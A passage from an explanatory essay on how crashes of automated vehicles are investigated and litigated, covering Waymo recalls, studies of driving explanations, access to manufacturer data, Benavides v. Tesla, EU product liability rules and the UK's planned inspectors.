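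NHTSA had asked about these matters before the January incident, in its letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked what role remote assistance played around school buses, what criteria the car or the agent used to decide that the car could proceed, and how Waymo designed and changed the agents' interface. It also requested all video of remote assistance in each incident and a short explanation of every decision that led to a possible violation. Where ordinary video didn't make a decision clear, NHTSA asked Waymo to add views of the perception, planning or other elements that had influenced it. This request is reasonable, but in a jointly trained system the displayed elements may not have influenced the decision.

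Waymo appears to have looked beyond its first explanation. It told The Independent that it had worked with the Austin district to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". Such data would help its vehicles recognise a bus's signals, a problem Waymo did not mention in the December recall.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway recalls show a different difficulty. On two days in April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. The company restricted freeway driving until it had put new measures in place. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes.

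According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo explained that its software had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The second fault calls for better perception, but a car that recognises the zone and enters anyway needs different priorities. Waymo's remedy addressed both faults. It also made cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone and gave remote assistance more scope to help. Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June.

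*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. Their dates show that the remedy was not enough, but they don't show which part of the explanation was wrong. If the incidents had stopped, it would have been just as hard to tell which part was right, because Waymo had changed several things at once.

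Waymo's next remedy was to take its cars off freeways altogether. This is a sensible precaution and should prevent further incidents, but it would work whatever the cause was, so it can't confirm any explanation. In Austin, Waymo refused the school district's request to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, but agreeing wouldn't have confirmed an explanation either, for the same reason.

### Do people judge better with an explanation?

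An investigator can't wait months to see if an incident recurs before deciding whether to believe an explanation, so it matters how explanations affect people's judgement. Researchers have studied this mainly with passengers and drivers, often by asking how they felt.

Omeiza (2022), in *Providing and Assessing Intelligible Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, ran a study with 101 participants to find out what passengers need from explanations in different driving scenarios. The measures included a quiz, questionnaires about trust and ratings of the explanations. The quiz is the most relevant measure for an inquiry, because a participant can rate an explanation highly and trust the car more while misunderstanding what it did.

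In a second study, 39 people rode in a driving simulator while Omeiza varied how accurate the car's perception was and how specific its explanations were. Omeiza mainly measured how safe and how anxious the passengers felt, and whether they wanted to take over. These measures matter for a taxi service, but they are ambiguous tests of an explanation. If the car keeps misidentifying objects, a passenger who feels less safe after hearing its explanations has probably understood them. Omeiza notes that comprehensive and faithful explanations could also give accident investigators clues, but designed these for passengers.

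In an earlier simulator study, *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) measured how people drove and how they felt when different messages accompanied automatic braking. Drivers preferred messages that gave the reason for braking, such as an obstacle ahead, and drove better with them than with messages that described only the car's action. Those who received both kinds of information drove most safely but had more negative feelings, so asking drivers only what they liked would not have identified the safest message.

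Explanations can increase confidence without increasing accuracy, and the clearest evidence of this comes from outside driving. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the sentiment of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with advice from an AI system. The advice improved their accuracy. Adding explanations made them more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong, but did not improve their accuracy further.

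The same thing could happen in an inquiry, and an average score could hide it. In a hypothetical test, investigators study 20 staged incidents with known causes, first without a written explanation and then, in a matched group, with one. The explanation is right in 15 incidents and wrong in 5.

| Incidents | Correct without explanation | Correct with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 15 with a right explanation | 9 | 14 |
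| 5 with a wrong explanation | 3 | 1 |
| All 20 | 12 | 15 |

The explanations raise the investigators' overall score from 60 to 75 percent, but make them much worse at incidents where the explanation is wrong. If half of the explanations were wrong, the same success rates would give an overall score of 57 percent, slightly worse than with no explanations. Real inquiries may be closer to the second case because they concentrate on situations the system handled badly. A fair test therefore has to include wrong explanations, and it should record how confident the investigators were in each answer.

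Mock accidents are a good way to test an explanation because the organisers know the true cause. Winfield, Jirotka and colleagues, who developed the ethical black box for robots, proposed staging accidents with real robots and volunteers playing the injured people, witnesses and investigators. The investigators would work from interviews and the robot's recorded data. This could reveal practical problems, such as a record that nobody can interpret. To measure whether an explanation helped, though, the organisers would also need to give a second team the same evidence without the explanation, and repeat the comparison with enough teams to rule out luck.

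The studies by Omeiza, Koo and Bansal did not test professional accident investigators. The closest evidence comes from the two Volvo engineers who reviewed explanations of the mining-truck incidents. They often disagreed, as did the reviewers of NHTSA's crash reports. Professional investigators may be better than volunteers at resisting a plausible but wrong explanation, or their experience may make them quicker to accept one that resembles an earlier case. Old cases such as Tempe would be a poor test of this, because many investigators already know the official answer, and that answer may be incomplete.

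## Who controls the evidence, and what do regulators and courts do with it?

Investigators can test an explanation only if they have the evidence behind it, and after most crashes the manufacturer holds nearly all of it. Outside cameras and marks on the road help establish what happened. To find out why, investigators need the car's logs, a tool to decode them, the exact software version and a computer that can replay the drive, and often only the manufacturer has all four.

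Investigators depend on manufacturers even for data from ordinary crash recorders. In *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance*, a TRL report for the UK government, Arnold and Perren (2022) explain that event data recorders store their data in proprietary formats. Bosch sells a retrieval kit that works with many makes, but Arnold and Perren estimated that investigators could get data from only 15 to 20 percent of vehicles on British roads. They expected that share to rise quickly as recorders became compulsory in new cars. Manufacturers may also hold data on location, steering and driver assistance, but police have to know that a record exists before they can request it. British police forces have no central place to share what they learn about these records.

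Automated driving makes investigators more dependent on the company, especially with an end-to-end car, whose records reveal little without the network. Few companies will willingly hand over the network's weights, so investigators may have to specify the tests and let the company run them. They then need to know that the company tested the same network the car was using. It would help if the car had logged a checksum of its weights before the crash, which is a short code that changes if any part of a file changes. The preprocessing code and calibration would need the same check.

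### Companies as parties to an inquiry

The NTSB handles this dependence by bringing companies into its investigations. It can make an organisation a party if the organisation's staff, products or activities were involved and it can supply qualified technical people. The parties' engineers help collect and check the facts in groups led by an NTSB investigator. Parties can't send lawyers or insurers as representatives, and they need the board's approval to release information about the investigation. They may propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members vote on the probable cause.

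When a company takes part in an investigation, the board gains expertise that it could hardly maintain itself, since it covers aircraft, ships, trains and pipelines as well as cars. In Tempe, Uber's engineers could explain that the software ignored an object's earlier positions when the object's label changed. An outsider with only the log would have seen a series of bad forecasts. Taking part also lets the company start repairs long before the final report.

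The main objection is that the company under investigation interprets its own data. Even without lying, its engineers can influence the findings by choosing which records to extract and which possible causes to mention, and they know that an injured person's lawyers may later read the facts they supply. Injured people and their families are not parties to the investigation, so nobody with the opposite interest takes part in the technical work. The arrangement is most reliable where a second device recorded the same thing, as Volvo's modules did for the Tempe car's speed, and least reliable for labels, forecasts and internal features, which only the company's software can display.

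The board can remove a party that breaks the rules. In April 2018 it removed Tesla from its inquiry into a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, after the company publicly blamed the driver before the board had checked the data. Tesla said it had withdrawn because the board wouldn't let it release information. Removing a party also deprives the board of help from the people who understand the system best.

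### Decoding the data without the manufacturer

Investigators can avoid some of this dependence by learning to read the records themselves. In October 2021 the Netherlands Forensic Institute, a government laboratory, announced that it had decoded driving data stored in Tesla cars. According to ETSC's *Dutch data extraction breakthrough could lead to better road crash investigations* (2021), the institute said it was the first research organisation to read and publish data beyond what the EDR provides.

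The Tesla data covered speed, accelerator position, steering angle, braking and Autopilot operation, and some of it could stay in the car for more than a year (Cyprus Mail's *Dutch forensic lab says it has decoded Tesla's driving data* (2021)). The Dutch forensic institute worked out how the recording system operated partly by examining the software in detail. It found the logged speeds accurate to within 1 km/h, according to NL Times' *Data collected by Tesla cars a goldmine for accident investigators* (2021).

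Dutch authorities could already obtain data from Tesla with a summons, but received only what they asked for. "You can't request what you don't know," Francis Hoogendijk of the institute told reporters. *Dutch Government Lab decodes Tesla driving data*, Drive Tesla Canada's retelling of a Reuters story, reports that Tesla had omitted some log files for the requested period from an earlier response. The decoding showed investigators which files to request, so it helped even those who still had to go through Tesla. The institute presented its method at a conference so that investigators in other countries could use it.

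Decoding has limits, though. It works only if the data is still in the car, and a manufacturer can change the format or strengthen the encryption in its next update, after which the laboratory has to start again. The institute could not say whether other carmakers stored as much data. Decoded logs also don't include a working copy of the driving network, so an investigator can read what the car did but can't rerun the network with the scene changed.

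### Benavides v. Tesla

That last problem mattered in a Florida lawsuit. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (100 km/h), killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

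The disputed evidence was a "collision snapshot", a package of video and driving data that the car assembled at the time of the crash. According to evidence at the trial, the car sent the snapshot to Tesla's servers within minutes and then marked its own copy for deletion, which was normal for these cars. Police and the plaintiffs asked for the data, but Tesla maintained that it did not have it.

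Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' crash reconstruction expert, examined a copy of the memory from the car's Autopilot computer with an independent hacker known as "greentheonly". They found traces of the snapshot, including its file name and checksum, and a record that the car had uploaded it. Tesla then located the data on its servers. Tesla's lawyers called the company's handling of the data clumsy but denied that it had tried to hide anything.

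The recovered data showed that Autopilot was steering and that the car had not told McGee to take over. Moore testified that the car's map data marked the area as restricted for Autosteer, Autopilot's steering function, yet the system stayed on. This testimony was relevant to whether Tesla should have limited where drivers could use Autosteer. McGee also contributed to the crash, because his foot was on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control. Tesla argued that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the collision.

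In August 2025 the jury found against Tesla and, according to the financial news site Parameter, assigned the company 33 percent of the responsibility. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* gives the award as $19.5 million for Benavides's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. If the first two sums are Tesla's 33 percent share, the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million. McGee had already settled separately. The plaintiffs had offered to settle with Tesla for $60 million, according to Fortune (2025).

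In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal was still pending in July, when business groups filed a brief supporting the company. They objected to the size of the punitive damages and to what they regarded as a new duty to fit non-standard safety features (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026)).

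Juries don't publish their reasons, so nobody can tell how much the recovered data affected the result. The verdict concerned the design of Autopilot and Tesla's warnings about it, and was not a ruling that the company had concealed evidence. The case shows that a right to request evidence can be of little use if the company is wrong about what evidence it has. These plaintiffs could check because they had money and expert help and the memory chip had survived, but most people injured by a car could not count on having those resources or on the data surviving.

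### When a European court can presume a defect

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, gives claimants another way to deal with missing or incomprehensible evidence. It treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to cover earlier products. However, under a recital in the new directive, a product that a software update has substantially modified counts as new from the date of that update, so an older car might come under the new rules if an update changes its driving enough.

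Under Article 9, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds once the claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The court must consider trade secrets and can protect them, for example by limiting who sees a document. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily accessible and understandable form. This could be as useful to a claimant as the disclosure itself, since a log in a proprietary format is almost unusable without the decoder.

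Under Article 10, the claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. But the court must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence as required;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

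A car without a compulsory recorder would probably not meet the second test, because the recorder preserves evidence but does not stop the car from hitting someone. If the defect is established and the damage is of a kind that typically follows from it, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

Article 10(4) applies when a claimant, despite any disclosure, faces excessive difficulty in proving the defect or the causal link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. If the claimant also shows that the defect or the causal link is likely, the court must presume whichever of the two the claimant could not prove, or both. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. A recital mentions machine learning as a source of complexity, along with cases where a claimant would have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

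Suppose the man with the cardboard box sues. Footage from a shop shows that he was in view for more than three seconds and that the car began to brake two seconds after he appeared. That should be enough to make his claim plausible. If the car is modular, disclosure may produce a log with the label "static object", and he can try to prove the defect in the ordinary way. If the car runs on one network with no such log, he may receive only the sensor data and a file of weights that no expert he can afford can interpret. He could then argue that he faces excessive difficulty.

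He would still need evidence that a defect was likely. He could calculate that the car would have stopped in time if it had braked a second sooner, and show that the same software version had been late to brake for other people carrying large objects. The calculation alone might not be enough, since it shows that earlier braking would have helped but not that the public was entitled to expect it.

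Manufacturers can reasonably object that the rule makes complexity a legal disadvantage, even for a system that crashes less often than human drivers. But they chose the design and are much better placed than a pedestrian to explain it. The rule also gives them a reason to keep intermediate outputs and archive old software versions, because a company that can't explain its car will struggle to rebut a presumption. How often the presumption applies will depend on what national courts accept as "likely" and "excessive", and no court has yet applied the rule to a driving network.

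### Britain's planned inspectors

A court case usually begins after someone has been hurt, and its main purpose is to settle a claim. Arnold and Perren wanted a separate public body to investigate crashes in order to learn from them. Their framework has three kinds of inquiry, which could run at the same time.

| | Police | In-use regulator | Independent investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Establish whether a person committed an offence | Establish whether the company met its obligations | Find causes and prevent a recurrence |
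| Main evidence | The scene, vehicles and witnesses | Data from the manufacturer and operator | Their own evidence, along with shared data |
| Possible result | Prosecution | Sanctions on the company | Safety recommendations |

They recommended that the independent body initially investigate every police-reported collision involving an automated vehicle, even if it only damaged property, because there would be too few crashes to find statistical patterns. They expected the regulator to leave much of the work on causes to the manufacturer, which makes the third kind of inquiry especially important. They also wanted manufacturers to supply data in a standard format and protect it from changes until investigators secure it.

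The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* provides for a regulator and independent inspectors. The UK government's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework*, published in December 2025, sets out how they are meant to work. The inspectors may investigate near misses as well as collisions. They can appoint outside experts and require access to evidence and premises, but they are expected to seek cooperation first. They don't assign blame, and their recommendations are not binding.

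The regulator has stronger enforcement powers. It can demand information, impose fines, suspend a vehicle's authorisation and, with a warrant, enter a company's premises and seize documents or equipment. Withholding required safety information, or giving false or misleading information, is a criminal offence. The offence is more serious if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of incident, and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Managers can go to prison in some cases. US law can also punish a company for an incomplete account. In November 2024, Cruise admitted filing a false report about the San Francisco crash to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

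Legal powers don't guarantee that inspectors can obtain or use evidence. The UK government has named proprietary software and encryption keys as possible obstacles, and has asked how inspectors could obtain evidence held outside the UK. Inspectors who seize a server containing a model's weights also need someone who can run the model.

The scheme was not yet fully working in late 2026. In the text of the Act updated to June, the part on authorising vehicles was still not in force. The government can't authorise any vehicle until Parliament has approved a statement of safety principles, and the government began consulting on a draft on 17 June (Lightwood (2026), in *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles*). The law firm CMS expects full implementation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).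 On 25 November, Members of Parliament were still debating how to regulate driverless vehicles (Salisbury (2026), in *IMI calls for mandatory competence in automated vehicle safety rules*).

The delay matters for early trials because the inspectors can investigate an incident only if an authorised automated vehicle was on the road. They could not investigate a crash during a trial with an unauthorised vehicle, although Arnold and Perren most wanted to study the first crashes.

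The planned Road Safety Investigation Branch is also unlikely to act as the independent body that Arnold and Perren thought it could be. The UK government committed to setting up a "data-led" branch in its *Road Safety Strategy* in January 2026, and Cycling UK's *A new era for road safety* describes the branch's task as studying collision patterns instead of individual incidents.

### What should stay confidential

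Companies have good reasons to keep some crash evidence private. A driving network's weights and training data can take years to produce, and a competitor could benefit from them without paying. Recordings may also reveal where passengers live, what they said in the car, or the faces of people nearby, such as the nine-year-old child in the Santa Monica footage.

Another argument for confidentiality is that an engineer who knows about an earlier fault is more likely to tell an investigator if the admission won't lead to a fine or a lawsuit. The British government therefore plans to let inspectors reuse data that the regulator has collected, but not to let the regulator demand the inspectors' evidence. The regulator may then have to gather the same evidence again, and could miss something that a witness told only the inspectors. The plans would allow inspectors to publish urgent safety information,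 which reduces this risk but doesn't help an injured person who needs the inspectors' evidence for a claim.

Secrecy also prevents other companies from learning from an incident. Arnold and Perren proposed a shared store of safety lessons, so that all manufacturers could learn from an unexpected danger that one manufacturer's car had encountered. Without something like it, each company may have to discover the same problem through its own crashes.

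In the United States, NHTSA has let companies claim three parts of a crash report as confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its permitted operating conditions, and the written account of the crash. Silva and colleagues had to leave most driver-assistance reports out of their study because the accounts were incomplete or redacted, but they excluded hardly any reports on automated driving systems for that reason. Tesla, which files most of the driver-assistance reports, has argued that competitors could use the details to compare the performance of its software versions.

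Competitors could probably use published crash details, but so could buyers and safety researchers, which is a reason to publish them. Reporting that a car braked late for a pedestrian reveals almost nothing about how to build a driving network, and companies that publish full accounts of their driverless cars' crashes continue to compete. The case for withholding weights, training data and identifiable video is much stronger, and investigators or court-appointed experts can examine those under restrictions without making them public.

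### Why a probable cause is not a verdict

A safety board and a court that have the same evidence use it to answer different questions. The NTSB aims to prevent future accidents, so it can name causes that were not illegal, such as a weak safety culture or too little government supervision. A court has to decide whether a particular defendant breached a legal duty or sold a defective product, whether that caused the harm, and, if so, what remedy or penalty to impose.

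US law bars the National Transportation Safety Board's reports, including the probable cause, from use as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Lawyers can generally use the facts its investigators collected, so a jury may see the same speeds and object labels and reach its own conclusion. This rule protects companies and individuals from a finding they could not contest as they would in court. It also lets the board speculate a little about prevention without deciding who pays.

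The Uber crash in Tempe had several legal and investigative outcomes. Uber settled with members of the victim's family less than two weeks after the crash. In 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. Later that year, the NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's inattention. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. These results don't contradict one another. The prosecutor's decision did not mean that Uber's software or supervision was adequate, and the settlement did not establish which software rule was at fault.

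Courts can also divide fault between parties, which safety boards don't do. The Benavides jury assigned Tesla 33 percent of the fault. That figure doesn't measure how much Autopilot physically contributed to the crash, or what share of such crashes a better design would have prevented. An engineer deciding what to change would need the counterfactual tests instead, and might reasonably start with the map restriction even if a court had assigned the driver all of the blame.
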